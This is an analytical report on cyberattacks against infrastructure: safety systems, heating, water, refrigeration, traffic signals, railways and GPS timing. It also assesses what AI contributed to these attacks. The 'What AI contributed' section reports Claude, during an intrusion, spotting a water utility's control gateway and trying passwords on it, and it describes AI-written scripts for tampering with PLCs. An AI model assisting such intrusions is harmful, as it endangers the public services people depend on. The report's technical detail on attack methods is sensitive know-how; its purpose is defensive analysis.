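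A mistake exposed the attackers in August 2017. The controllers ran three processors in parallel and compared their results, and when Triton's code failed one of these checks, the system shut down part of the plant, as designed. A similar shutdown in June had looked like an ordinary fault. Nobody was hurt. Investigators found no tool for making the process itself dangerous, so the attackers' next step is unknown. Had the code worked, though, a plant that handles toxic and explosive gases would have been running without its last automatic protection.

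Triton is the strongest evidence that a plant with a safety system is still vulnerable, but it also shows how much harder the system makes an attack. The attackers spent about three years on a single site and still triggered the protection they were trying to remove.

### FrostyGoop in Lviv

The malware Dragos named FrostyGoop did a much simpler job. On 22 January 2024, about 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, in western Ukraine, lost their heating in freezing weather. Attackers had entered the heating company's network in April 2023, probably through a flaw in a router. FrostyGoop sent commands that made the heating controllers report wrong measurements, and the system pumped cold water to the buildings. The attackers also installed an older version of the controllers' software, which gave the operators less information. Repairs took almost two days.

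The controllers used Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that does not check who is sending a command. The attackers still had to know what the values meant, but a heating network is far easier to understand than a centrifuge hall. They also did not need to defeat a safety system, because safety devices generally act when something gets too hot, too fast or too full, not when radiators go cold. An attacker who only wants to withhold a service can often avoid safety systems, which were the hardest obstacle for the Triton attackers.

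### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025 attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a large power plant that also supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, describes the data-wiping malware they used and their attacks on equipment at the farms. According to *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, the attackers damaged the units that pass readings and commands between a site and the grid, so the grid companies could no longer monitor or control those sites remotely.

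But nobody lost electricity or heat. At the large plant, the attackers stole data over a long period before they tried to destroy anything, and the wiper they used failed, according to Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*.

The attackers came closer at a second, smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 people. CERT Polska took more than three months to reconstruct what happened there, which it describes in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The attackers started at a wind farm, moved through the local grid company's private mobile network for its equipment, and found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default password. They explored the plant's network for a week. Then they stopped several PLCs and set passwords on them so that staff could not restart them normally.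 A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down.

Operators reset the controllers to factory settings and restored their programs from backups. They began while the intruder was still in the network, and finished quickly enough that no customer noticed. The plant first blamed its contractor, because maintenance was under way that day. CERT Polska investigated only because it knew about the other attacks.

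Stopping a controller takes much less process knowledge than making it do something harmful. The intruders had explored the plant but still missed some of the machinery. They failed to reach one make of motor drive because they tried the wrong port, which suggests they hadn't examined the drive properly.

Investigators still disagree about who did it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the Polish team blamed a group linked to Russia's FSB security service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos had blamed, with moderate confidence, a different group connected to Sandworm.

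### Water, power and refrigeration in 2026

The 2026 attacks hit a larger number of small sites, most with little protection. In late July, hackers attacked water systems in several American states. Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* that some utilities took their systems offline and worked by hand, and that some issued boil-water notices. In some towns, the hackers changed the water pressure.

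A federal advisory that month, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), described a campaign against water, energy and local government that had caused disruption and financial loss "in a few cases". The main suspect is CyberAv3ngers, a group in Iran's Revolutionary Guards also known as Shahid Kaveh. In late 2023 the group broke into controllers in American water systems and mostly put political messages on their screens.

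IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) summarises Unit 42's study of how CyberAv3ngers changed. The group used no custom malware. It rented servers, probably installed the manufacturers' own engineering software on them, and connected to controllers that owners had left open to the internet. To the victim, this could look like an engineer at work. The group could then copy, change or delete a controller's program and alter the numbers on operators' screens. It also rewrote safety logic and weakened alarms. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) describes this move from defacement to sabotage of safety functions as a sign that the group is growing bolder.

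The group had prepared for a long time. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign* (2026) reports that between February 2025 and August 2026 the group expanded its tools from one manufacturer's controllers to those of several. According to IntelFusions, software for a new kind of industrial system appeared on one of its machines roughly every month in spring 2026. This knowledge of the equipment helps an attacker communicate with controllers, but the published findings don't show how well the group understood the individual water systems those controllers operate.

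The British case is much less certain. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) relays a *Telegraph* report that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a power plant, which then closed for four days. The wider electricity supply was unaffected. Neither the type of plant nor the equipment involved was public in August. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, an industrial security company, had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents. Unit 42 later found that CyberAv3ngers had targeted British energy companies. That is consistent with these accounts, but it doesn't show whether the hackers stopped the plant or its staff closed it as a precaution.

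On 11 and 12 October hackers changed the settings of refrigeration controllers at about 700 French shops, out of some 10,000 supermarkets in the country. Martin's *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (2026) reports extensive food losses and at least 15 fires. The victims also included butchers, a slaughterhouse and food-processing plants. The same hackers caused moderate disruption at several small hydroelectric plants. On 9 November France blamed the group Shahid Kaveh, citing traces of Farsi as well as servers that the group had used to examine other industrial equipment. Al-Monitor's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges* (2026) describes the attacks as the first cyber sabotage on such a scale in France.

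Commercial fridges have a defrost cycle that warms them to melt ice, and the attackers caused the fires by forcing some units to heat and defrost continuously. They did not need to know each shop, because the same few models of controller run refrigeration in thousands of places. An attacker who learns one model can use that knowledge hundreds of times. Stuxnet's makers, by contrast, had to learn a system that existed only at Natanz.

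A second wave reached at least 11 European countries in early November. At three sites of France's national blood service, attackers raised the temperature and defrost settings through a company that supplied refrigeration equipment. *Cyberattacks sabotage French blood banks after supermarkets hit* (James, 2026) cites a French report that they changed one setting from about minus 30 degrees Celsius to 110. The blood service told Martin (2026, *French blood service hit by Europe-wide cyberattacks on refrigeration*) that its alarms had caught the changes early. Staff regained control of some units, moved the contents of others, and lost no blood products. In Athens, a technician restored a butcher's cold store in about two hours, and the meat did not spoil.

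Nobody has established who carried out the second wave. France's report covered only October. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, told Sabin that Russia was "a reasonable first suspect". Researchers at Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, think the Iranian group or an affiliate was probably behind both waves. Belgium's cybersecurity agency said it might never be possible to identify the attackers.

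### What AI contributed

Nobody has reported AI in FrostyGoop or any of the earlier attacks. Since December 2025 the record has been mixed.

| Case | Physical effect | AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Turbine stopped briefly; remote control of wind and solar farms lost | Unknown at the energy sites; suspected in a wiper at the manufacturer |
| Water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, winter 2025–2026 | None | Established |
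| Israeli food producer, reported mid-2026 | Compressors destroyed | Unknown |
| US water systems, summer 2026 | Pressure changed in some towns | Unknown |
| Siemens PLCs, August 2026 warning | None confirmed | Established, for writing a script |
| British power plant, reported August 2026 | Four-day shutdown | Unknown |
| French shops, October 2026 | Spoiled food, at least 15 fires | Suspected |
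| European refrigeration, including French blood stores, November 2026 | Spoiled food; no blood lost | Unknown |

Investigators have confirmed no physical damage in the two cases where they have established AI use. That could partly reflect which evidence they happened to get, since investigators of a damaged plant rarely see the attackers' computers. At the smaller Polish plant, CERT Polska concluded from the timing of some commands that the attackers had automated them, but an ordinary script would leave the same pattern.

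The best-documented case is in Monterrey, where the intruder who breached nine Mexican government bodies with help from Claude also entered the city's water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Claude, with no instructions about industrial systems, identified one server as a gateway towards the utility's control equipment and a valuable target. Until then, according to Help Net Security, the intruder had been looking for data to steal. Claude then tried likely passwords, but none worked because the utility had chosen decent ones. Dragos found no sign that the intruder saw anything behind the gateway.

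Claude pointed a thief to industrial equipment the thief had not been looking for, and more capable intruders could make more of such a suggestion. But it only recognized the gateway, as many network engineers would have, and did not get far enough to show that it could work out which pump or valve to misuse. Help Net Security therefore goes too far in concluding that the model supplied "exactly the ingredient" whose absence had kept such attacks rare.

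On 19 August, five American agencies, including CISA, the NSA and the FBI, warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against Siemens S7 controllers, which are common in factories and utilities. The script could read and change a controller's memory, settings and program. In the advisory, quoted by SecurityWeek, the agencies wrote that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools. The hackers had mainly scouted and tested, and the agencies had not confirmed destructive attacks, according to a summary by George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI. The advisory doesn't identify the hackers, according to CyberInsider.

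The agencies' claim about expertise is plausible for this kind of script. Free software libraries for communicating with Siemens controllers have existed for years, and the attackers used them, so the model only had to combine existing parts. A competent programmer could have done the same in days or weeks. The model reduced the work in what was already the easiest stage of an attack, because changing a value on a controller is easy compared with knowing which change will do harm.

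Recorded Future uses the name GreenJuliett for activity that overlaps with CyberAv3ngers, a group that has already caused damage. In October 2024 OpenAI banned accounts that the group had used to research default controller passwords and draft scripts. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports that two years later, on servers the group probably uses, Recorded Future found chat applications for Persian speakers and a program that connects several AI models to one interface. This set-up would let the group switch models if one company banned it. Other servers linked to the group had communicated with servers hosting Claude, but Recorded Future has not confirmed that anyone misused the model.

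Recorded Future also hasn't tied GreenJuliett's servers to the refrigeration attacks or established whether AI played a part in them. The suspicion that it did comes from an Israeli incident responder, who told NPR that AI seemed to be helping Iranian hackers understand industrial refrigeration quickly (Sabin, 2026, *Iran's hackers are building out an AI arsenal*). Incident responders see evidence that outsiders don't, so the remark deserves some weight, but no public evidence supports it. Sabin had reported in early November that nothing clearly linked the attacks to AI.

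Claroty sells security products for industrial equipment. Sean Tufts, one of its technology chiefs, told Sabin that the company had used AI to repeat six months of manual research on Danfoss refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6. French authorities had named Danfoss controllers among those attacked in October.

Claroty benefits if customers believe the threat is growing, and Sabin's report doesn't explain how the company ran the comparison. Claroty's staff had also done the research before, and repeating research is usually easier than doing it first. They presumably knew what to ask and could recognise a correct answer, which a newcomer might not. But even if a real attacker needed a hundred times as much money and time, the work would cost $600 and take about two days. This suggests that specialists no longer need months to learn how a common piece of equipment works.

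The attacker's remaining work depends on the target. Textbooks cover refrigeration, so a good model can probably explain what will damage a compressor, though no published investigation has shown a model planning physical damage in a real attack. A plant with its own custom program is harder to work out. However, the Iranian group copied programs from the controllers it reached, and a model could help interpret such a file, including any labels the engineers had left in it. The attacker could not learn from it whether a relief valve physically works or whether a night-shift operator will notice the attack. In the AI Security Institute's simulated industrial network, a model sometimes completed the whole attack unaided, but the simulation had no operators who could close a valve by hand.

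### War and open controllers

People who defend industrial equipment mostly don't think AI is the main reason for the rise in attacks. Tufts, who supplied the 28-minute figure, told Sabin that geopolitics was driving more of the increase than AI was. Tufts said the Iranians, who are at war with the United States, have "taken the gloves off". Mueller reported more probing of internet-connected industrial equipment but found it hard to tell how much involved AI.

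CyberAv3ngers' history supports this view. In 2023 the group could already reach water controllers, but it chose to display slogans. By 2026 it had better tools and was willing to do damage, and it was changing safety logic. AI may have helped with the tools, though Unit 42's findings, as IntelFusions summarises them, don't mention it. War better explains the change in aims.

The other explanation is the number of controllers that anyone can reach over the internet. Between September and November 2025, the security company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated attempts to read values from Modbus equipment, aimed at 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries. All the attempts to change values came from a single machine. If the others held back more by choice than for lack of ability, a conflict could quickly end that restraint, with or without better AI.

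Mike Searight, an adviser to the security company Elisity, said of the refrigeration and water attacks that "nobody looked until it made the news". However, the US Environmental Protection Agency had already tried to make water utilities adopt basic security measures during the Biden administration, but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

War is a better explanation for Iran's attacks than for attacks by criminals or lone hackers, who have mostly left industrial equipment alone. Cheap expertise could matter more to them than to states, because a state can pay engineers for six months and they usually can't. Almost the only evidence so far of such people using AI to try to reach industrial controls is the attempt in Monterrey, which could not get past a password.

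Owners can prevent many of these attacks without knowing whether AI helped write the tools. IntelFusions reports that Unit 42's main advice is to take controllers off the open internet and require a second login step for remote access. But shops and small utilities often depend on a contractor who services their equipment remotely. The French blood service had its own alarms and was still exposed through its supplier.

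## Road signals, railways and connected vehicles

A small industrial control system runs the traffic lights at a road junction, usually from a roadside cabinet. Like the heating controllers in Lviv, some traffic controllers accept commands from anyone who can connect to them. But the cabinet normally contains a conflict monitor, which works independently of the controller's software and limits what a remote attacker can do.

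### Inside the cabinet

Wire loops under the road detect the metal in passing cars, and some junctions use cameras or radar instead. The signal controller combines these readings with a timing plan, which sets the order of the green lights, the minimum and maximum length of each, and the yellow and red intervals between them. The simplest controllers repeat the plan all day without using traffic readings. Others keep the main road green until a car waits on the side street, or adjust the green time on every approach to match demand.

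A plan can also coordinate neighbouring junctions, which need matching clocks, so some controllers get the time from satellites. A cable or radio link carries information to a control centre and returns new timings. Because the controller stores its plan, the lights keep working if the link fails, although a row of junctions may gradually lose coordination.

The conflict monitor checks the controller's output to the lamps. *Green Lights Forever* (Ghena, Beyer and colleagues, 2014) describes a monitor whose permitted combinations are set by wires on a circuit board. If the controller turns on two greens that the board doesn't connect, or makes a yellow or red too short, the monitor overrides it and the lights usually flash red. A technician then has to visit the junction to reset it.

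A hacker who takes over a signal controller remotely can change its timings but can't rewire the circuit board that determines which signals may be green together. An attempt to show green in all directions therefore triggers flashing red, and drivers have to take turns, as they do when a power cut darkens the lights. The hacker can still cause congestion with permitted combinations, such as a red that lasts for minutes or a green too short to clear the queue. So a remote attack is more likely to result in congestion or flashing red than in green in all directions. However, Ning, Zhang and Remias showed in a laboratory that an attacker with enough access to a cabinet's equipment could defeat this protection (*Understanding the Security of Traffic Signal Infrastructure*, 2019).

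### The Michigan field test

Ghena and colleagues tested a working traffic signal system with the cooperation of the Michigan road agency that ran it. The agency had just under a hundred signals, linked by radio because they were spread over a large area. The radio traffic was unencrypted, the devices still had their factory passwords, and a connection at any one point gave access to every junction. The researchers connected through a radio more than half a mile away and reached a controller at another junction. They then changed the lights at a real T-junction on command.

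The researchers had to be within range and needed a radio from the same manufacturer, a type the public can't usually buy. An AI agent on a server abroad could not have got in that way without an accomplice nearby. However, the researchers also found several controllers of the same model that anyone could reach over the internet.

The monitor prevents collisions, but an attacker can trip it remotely, and only a technician on site can reset it. Ghena and colleagues therefore warned that lights could fail faster than crews could repair them. If a city had 1,000 signals and ten repair crews, and each visit took an hour, the crews would need 100 hours, or just over four days of work around the clock. They would also have to disconnect the junctions first, or the attacker could trip the same monitors again.

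A hacker could instead shift the timings of neighbouring junctions slightly, so that the result looked like poor planning. A Boston study cited by Ghena and colleagues estimated that better timings at 60 junctions would save the city $1.2 million a year, or about $55 per junction per day. An attacker could presumably choose worse timings than Boston's old ones, but sabotage subtle enough to escape notice would probably have to last for months to cost much.

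### False data from vehicles

An attacker may not need to break into a traffic signal controller if it sets its timings from data that passing cars transmit. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (2018), Chen, Yin and colleagues examined such a system, I-SIG, which was sponsored by the US Department of Transportation and had reduced total delay by 26.6 percent in tests at real junctions. I-SIG plans upcoming green lights using the position and speed that connected vehicles broadcast. A digital certificate proves which vehicle sent a message, but not that the reported position is true.

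The researchers first tried every false message they could construct on simulated traffic. False data from a single vehicle raised total delay by up to 68.1 percent, enough to make I-SIG worse for drivers than an ordinary signal. If an ordinary signal delayed drivers by a total of 100 minutes, I-SIG would cut that to about 73 minutes, and the attack would raise it to about 123.

One vehicle among a hundred or more had such disproportionate influence because I-SIG's designers had limited how far ahead the roadside computer planned. It had only a few seconds to calculate a plan. Within that limit, the program first minimized the number of vehicles left waiting, and a false report of one late arrival could determine the whole plan.

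I-SIG also had a weakness that more computing power would not fix. Until at least 95 percent of vehicles have the equipment, the system has to estimate where the others are, and false data could make it count tens of cars that did not exist. Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a real junction near the University of Michigan, using vehicle counts they made by hand from an hour of video. Queues in the left-turn lanes grew until they blocked the lanes beside them. During the jam, 22 percent of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally took half a minute.

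*Congestion Attack on CV-based Traffic Signal Control*, the researchers' summary of their work, acknowledges that one vehicle can attack only one junction. To jam a whole district, an attacker would need accomplices in many cars, or malware that had already infected many cars.

In *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs*, Stern and Kiani (2026) tested a controller that learns its own timings through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different choices and receives a higher score when vehicles wait less. They compared it with a fixed-plan controller in simulations of four junctions in Hennepin County, Minnesota, using the county's real traffic patterns for busy and quiet periods. They added false vehicles to the counts at five levels of severity, averaging roughly one to five extra vehicles, and did ten 45-minute runs at each level.

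The learning controller left fewer vehicles stopped than the fixed plan when its counts were accurate, but its performance worsened as the false counts grew. The fixed plan did not use the counts, so its results did not change. At busy times neither controller could keep up with the traffic, but the learning controller still did better until the researchers corrupted its data.

Fixed-time signals are immune to false traffic counts, but a hacker who gets into the controller can still rewrite their timing plan. Stern is therefore too generous in calling them "bulletproof when it comes to cybersecurity" in the University of Minnesota's *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*. The researchers studied four junctions and trained their controller on only ten short simulated runs, so the results don't predict how a commercial product would handle an attack.

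Stern suggests having junctions compare their vehicle counts. If one junction counts 20 cars leaving for the next, and the next counts 60 arriving from it, at least one count is probably wrong. The researchers didn't test this defence in the simulation, and it would be weaker if an attacker could falsify the counts at both junctions.

### What has changed since the older studies

Most roads are not yet exposed to these attacks through vehicle data. Stern and Kiani write that connected and automated vehicles are not yet widely used, and the University of Minnesota says cities have not yet installed learning-based control on real signals. When Chen and colleagues did their work, the US government was proposing to require the radio equipment in all new cars, but it withdrew the proposal in 2023.

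Ordinary signal controllers have changed too, but unevenly. Newer ones are often small Linux computers, which are easier to update than the specialised controllers in Michigan but also more familiar to hackers and language models. The municipality that took part in the 2019 cabinet study patched its vulnerable cabinets and alerted neighbouring counties. In Michigan, the manufacturer had fixed one serious flaw before the researchers arrived, but the agency's controllers ran older software and the update notes did not mention the fix. The manufacturer told the researchers that it had followed the industry standard and that "it is that standard which does not include security".

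It is hard to tell how many signals have better protection today, because thousands of American cities, counties and states own them and replace them on their own schedules. If signal controllers last as long as other industrial equipment, many that were new in 2014 are still in use.

Recent software also has serious flaws. *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers* (Gao and Liu, 2026) reports 17 in three controllers whose code is public. Two of the three had controlled real junctions in trials, one in Helsinki and the other in Orlando. An attacker could trigger four of the flaws over a network without logging in. Seven arose without an attacker, in ordinary operation or after a fault.

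In some tests, the controllers requested conflicting greens. Gao and Liu ran the software without a roadside cabinet, so these results don't show what drivers would have seen, and a working conflict monitor should have switched the junction to flashing red. Another flaw, which may be more worrying, halved the time pedestrians had to start and finish crossing, from ten seconds to five in the test. A monitor that checks only for conflicting lights and for short yellows and reds might not catch that.

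### Attacks on roads and vehicles

Real incidents have mostly used simpler methods than these studies did. The table includes the Jeep case, a demonstration by researchers, because it led to a recall.

| Case | What the attacker needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles signals, 2006 (attack) | Inside knowledge and a login | Congestion at important junctions; four days to restore four signals |
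| Jeep and related models, 2015 (demonstration) | Remote software | Engine switched off in one moving car; about 1.4 million vehicles recalled |
| Moscow taxis, 2022 (attack) | Remote software | Traffic jam of less than an hour |
| Polish trains, 2023 (attack) | A radio transmitter | 25 trains stopped on one day, with an average delay of seven minutes |
| US pedestrian crossings, 2025 (attack) | A wireless connection from close by | False voice messages |

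Two of Los Angeles's own traffic engineers attacked the city's signals during a labour dispute in August 2006. Prosecutors alleged that they used a supervisor's stolen login to reprogram four critical junctions and then locked their colleagues out, according to The Register (2007). Automotive Fleet reported that they gave the busiest approaches extremely long red lights. *Traffic engineers admit hacking* (Olivarez-Giles, 2008) describes a different method, in which they disconnected the signal control boxes. Nobody reported an accident, but the signals took four days to return to full operation. The engineers pleaded guilty and received two years' probation.

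They needed only four junctions because they knew which ones mattered. An outsider can now find the busiest junctions on an online map, so getting the login is the harder part. A conflict monitor would have helped little, because a long red light is a permitted state.

On 1 September 2022, attackers caused a traffic jam in Moscow without touching the signals. They placed false orders that sent several dozen drivers for Yandex's taxi service to one district at once. Yandex said the jam lasted less than an hour, according to VOI's *Moscow Traffic Concluding Hackers Call Online Taxis At The Same Time*, and pointed to software that detects such orders. This is the nearest real counterpart to the false-data studies, because the attackers caused congestion by sending believable requests to a working system. The difference is that the taxis were real vehicles that added to the traffic, while the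 vehicles in the simulations were imaginary.

The hacks of American pedestrian crossings were less serious. In April 2025 pedestrians in Palo Alto, Menlo Park and Redwood City heard AI-generated imitations of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg when they used crossings with voice messages. Hernandez, in *Crosswalk signals were hacked because of a weak password*, reported from public records that California's transport department, Caltrans, had never changed the manufacturer's passwords. The attacker had to stand near each device with a phone. Older crossings that kept their audio in a central box were not affected.

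GeekWire, a technology site, judged a similar incident in Seattle "more nuisance than threat". That is a fair description of a joke, but blind pedestrians rely on these messages, and Caltrans turned the audio off until it could secure the devices. The Almanac, a local newspaper, reported that the manufacturer later limited password attempts and let cities disable the wireless connection.

Cars are a larger target because a maker installs the same electronics in many models. In 2015 researchers switched off a moving Jeep's engine over the internet, and Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the US to update their software, according to Fortune (2015). CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, said an attacker would need access to the Sprint mobile network, which some of the vehicles used. The company said that no criminal had remotely hacked one of its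 vehicles and that it knew of no injuries, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns*.

The Jeep case is the strongest evidence here that a remote software attack could directly endanger people on the road, but it does not show that anyone could have stopped 1.4 million cars at once. An attacker would have had to reach each car and adapt the attack to different models, while the mobile company could block the connection for all of them. Since July 2024 the EU has required makers of new cars to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a model's life, but many older connected cars remain in use.

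### Stopping trains by radio

On railways, a system called an interlocking does the job of the conflict monitor. When staff request a route for a train, the interlocking clears the signal only if the track switches are in position and no conflicting route is in use. Most railway signalling also defaults to red when it fails. As on the roads, an attacker can therefore stop traffic much more easily than cause a collision.

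In late August 2023, attackers stopped trains in several parts of Poland without having to deal with the interlocking. They used the older analogue version of radio-stop, an emergency function that lets staff who see a danger halt all the trains nearby. It brakes every train that receives a particular radio signal and does not check who sent it. Notes from Poland (2023) reported that some railway staff also heard the Russian national anthem over their radios, although a cybersecurity website described the incidents as most likely a prank. Police arrested two men, one of them a police officer.

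On 29 August, after the arrests, somebody stopped 25 passenger trains in four provinces, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*. The rail operator said that radio-stop was separate from traffic control and that passengers had been in no danger. Yaniv Mallet of the railway security company Cylus said in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* that the designers had not regarded a stopped train as a concern. They had planned for emergency stops and had not allowed for somebody deliberately stopping trains all day.

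Poland's internal security agency (ABW) took a later case more seriously. In *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*, it accuses a 57-year-old man of repeatedly stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław from March 2024 and creating a risk of a major disaster. Investigators needed more than a year, but they could catch him in the act because he had to transmit near the trains. They couldn't have caught a hacker working through servers abroad that way.

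Poland is replacing the old radios with a digital system, which the operator, PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe, expects to greatly reduce the risk of false stop signals. Its *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026) reports planned coverage of about 1,500 kilometres of line for early 2026. That is only about a tenth of the whole project, which Railway PRO's *Poland completes installation of GSM-R on the Central Railway Line* puts at about 14,000 kilometres.

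Hackers can also disrupt railways through ordinary computers. Stern and Kiani cite a 2021 attack on Iran's transport ministry that delayed or cancelled hundreds of trains, although the state railway company denied at the time that its services had been disrupted.

### Where an AI agent could help

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an AI agent attacking road signals or railway signalling. The only known use of AI in the incidents above was to imitate voices at the American crossings. Microsoft couldn't confirm that CyberStrikeAI played a part in the 2026 intrusion at a national rail operator, where the intruders sought data and access.

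An agent would have done little to help the Polish attackers, who needed a transmitter near the track. It might have helped more in Los Angeles, where the attack depended on a supervisor's login. Agents have repeatedly stolen logins from office networks, and a city's control centre runs largely on ordinary office computers. From there an intruder may be able to send new timings to every junction the centre manages. The protocol that many American controllers use is a published standard, so a capable model could probably understand it without months of research.

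City staff could disconnect the control centre and let each junction run on the timings stored in its cabinet. If the agent had already replaced those timings, technicians would have to visit the junctions to reload the originals, starting with the busiest.

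## Satellite positioning, network time and air traffic

Some traffic lights set their clocks by satellite. Aircraft, ships and mobile networks depend much more heavily on the same satellite signals, which an attacker can interfere with by radio without hacking anything. Air traffic control also needs ground networks that resemble an internet provider's, and hacking is a more realistic threat to those networks.

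### How a receiver finds its position and the time

The US Global Positioning System (GPS) is the best-known satellite navigation system. Europe, Russia and China run others that work in much the same way. Each satellite carries atomic clocks and continuously broadcasts the time and its own position. The signal takes about 0.07 seconds to reach the ground, and the receiver multiplies that delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite.

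The receiver's own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, which makes every distance wrong by the same amount. For each satellite *i*, the receiver therefore measures

ρᵢ = |r − sᵢ| + cb

Here ρᵢ is the measured distance, r is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the satellite's position, c is the speed of light and b is the error in the receiver's clock. The three coordinates of the receiver's position and the clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs four satellites. Solving the equations gives it an accurate time as well as a position. A receiver fixed to a mast at a known location needs only one satellite to get the time.

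Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, a millionth of a second. If the timing of one satellite's signal is wrong by a microsecond, the receiver miscalculates its distance to that satellite by about 300 metres. If all the signals are late by the same amount, the receiver treats the delay as an error in its own clock, so it calculates the correct position but the wrong time.

### What radio can do and what software can do

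Satellite signals arrive with less than a millionth of a billionth of a watt, so jamming them with noise takes little power. Spoofing, or sending false signals, is harder to do well but usually more dangerous, because a receiver that accepts them may show a wrong position or time with no warning, while a jammed receiver usually shows that it has lost the signal.

Jamming and spoofing satellite signals both require a radio transmitter within range. In 2012 a driver plugged a cheap jammer into a company truck to hide from the employer's tracking system, and disrupted satellite-based landing equipment at Newark airport only because the truck was nearby. Powerful military transmitters can affect aircraft hundreds of kilometres away, since nothing at altitude blocks the signal, but even that range is small compared with how far a computer worm can spread.

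Malware alone therefore can't jam or spoof satellite signals. An AI agent could help someone write the software for a spoofing transmitter, or could conceivably take over a suitable transmitter already in place. Otherwise, a person has to obtain a transmitter and put it in position, as the attackers who stopped Polish trains did.

Software can reach the systems that use satellite signals. Many receivers that supply time to data centres and mobile networks have a management page on the owner's network. An intruder with the right login could change a receiver's settings or switch it off.

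Time servers may be a better target, because one server sets the clocks of many computers. In November 2012, two servers at the US Naval Observatory accidentally gave the year as 2000 for nearly an hour. This caused login failures at some organisations, because common login systems reject a computer whose clock is wrong by more than a few minutes. An intruder who controlled a company's time server could cause the same failures deliberately, though computers that compare several servers would probably ignore the false one.

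Map and traffic services are also exposed because they rely on positions that phones report. In 2016, Gang Wang and colleagues showed that scripts could pose as large numbers of phones using the navigation app Waze and create fake traffic jams on its map. Such an attack misleads drivers without interfering with satellite signals or receivers. It suits an AI agent much better than jamming satellite signals does, because it takes place entirely online.

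### How long a clock lasts without satellites

A mobile mast that loses its satellite signal keeps running for a time on its own clock. Holdover is how long that clock stays accurate enough to use. If the clock gains or loses a constant fraction *d* of a second every second, its error after *t* seconds is *d* × *t*, so holdover is the permitted error divided by *d*.

Many 4G and 5G networks need neighbouring masts to be synchronised, with a usual tolerance of 1.5 microseconds. A clock that drifts by one part in ten billion exceeds this after 15,000 seconds (0.0000015 ÷ 0.0000000001), or about 4.2 hours.

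| Drift | Example | Time until 1.5 microseconds wrong | Time until one second wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part in a million | Ordinary quartz | 1.5 seconds | Nearly 12 days |
| One part in ten billion | Good temperature-controlled quartz | 4.2 hours | About 317 years |
| One part in a trillion | A good atomic clock | 17 days | Over 30,000 years |

These figures assume that each clock starts exactly right and drifts at a constant rate. Real clocks speed up or slow down with temperature and age, so holdover is often shorter. Once a mast's clock has drifted too far, its transmissions interfere with those of neighbouring masts, and customers get slow or dropped connections. The operator may have to switch that mast off to protect the others.

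Traffic signals tolerate much larger timing errors. A clock must be wrong by whole seconds before it disrupts coordination between junctions, and many American signal controllers can keep time by counting the cycles of mains electricity. A badly wrong clock might start the rush-hour plan at three in the morning, but it would not make any junction unsafe, because the controller still times the yellow and red intervals and the conflict monitor prevents conflicting greens.

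### The timing fault of January 2016

On 25 January 2016, 15 GPS satellites, half of those in service, began broadcasting a faulty correction for converting GPS's internal time to UTC, the international standard for civil time. *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly*, by Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues, puts the error at about 13 microseconds. The last satellite returned to normal after nearly 14 hours.

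This was an accident. According to the US Air Force's statement, reproduced in RNT Foundation's *GPS Anomaly* (2016), the problem originated in ground software and began when the oldest satellite was removed from the system. Operators took more than eight hours from the first faulty broadcast to verify that users had a problem. They then uploaded correct data to all 15 satellites in about an hour and a half, roughly eight times their normal rate.

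Positioning continued to work because receivers calculate position from GPS's internal time, and the fault affected only the conversion to UTC. iTnews' *Satellite failure caused global GPS timing anomaly* quotes a physicist who converted 13 microseconds into a position error of nearly four kilometres. The arithmetic is correct, but it does not apply here.

However, *The Effects of the January 2016 UTC Offset Anomaly* (2017) reports that the fault put many thousands of GPS-controlled clocks out by about 13 microseconds, almost nine times the tolerance of the mobile networks described above. An engineer at an American national laboratory told the RNT Foundation that companies throughout the electricity industry had detected the error. Chronos, a British timing company, called it one of the most significant problems GPS timing users had ever had, according to GPS World's *World dodges GPS bullet*.

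Many other receivers in range of the same satellites kept the right time because their software checked the faulty correction's reference date and ignored the correction. The date was in May 2014, and GPS's published specification treats each correction as valid for only about six days. Kovach and colleagues found that every place on Earth could receive at least one correct version throughout the fault, so these receivers always had an alternative.

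The same check would help less against an attacker, who could attach a believable date to a false correction. Kovach and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed selection method would not catch such a correction. A receiver can guard against this by comparing the satellites' time with a good local clock or another satellite system.

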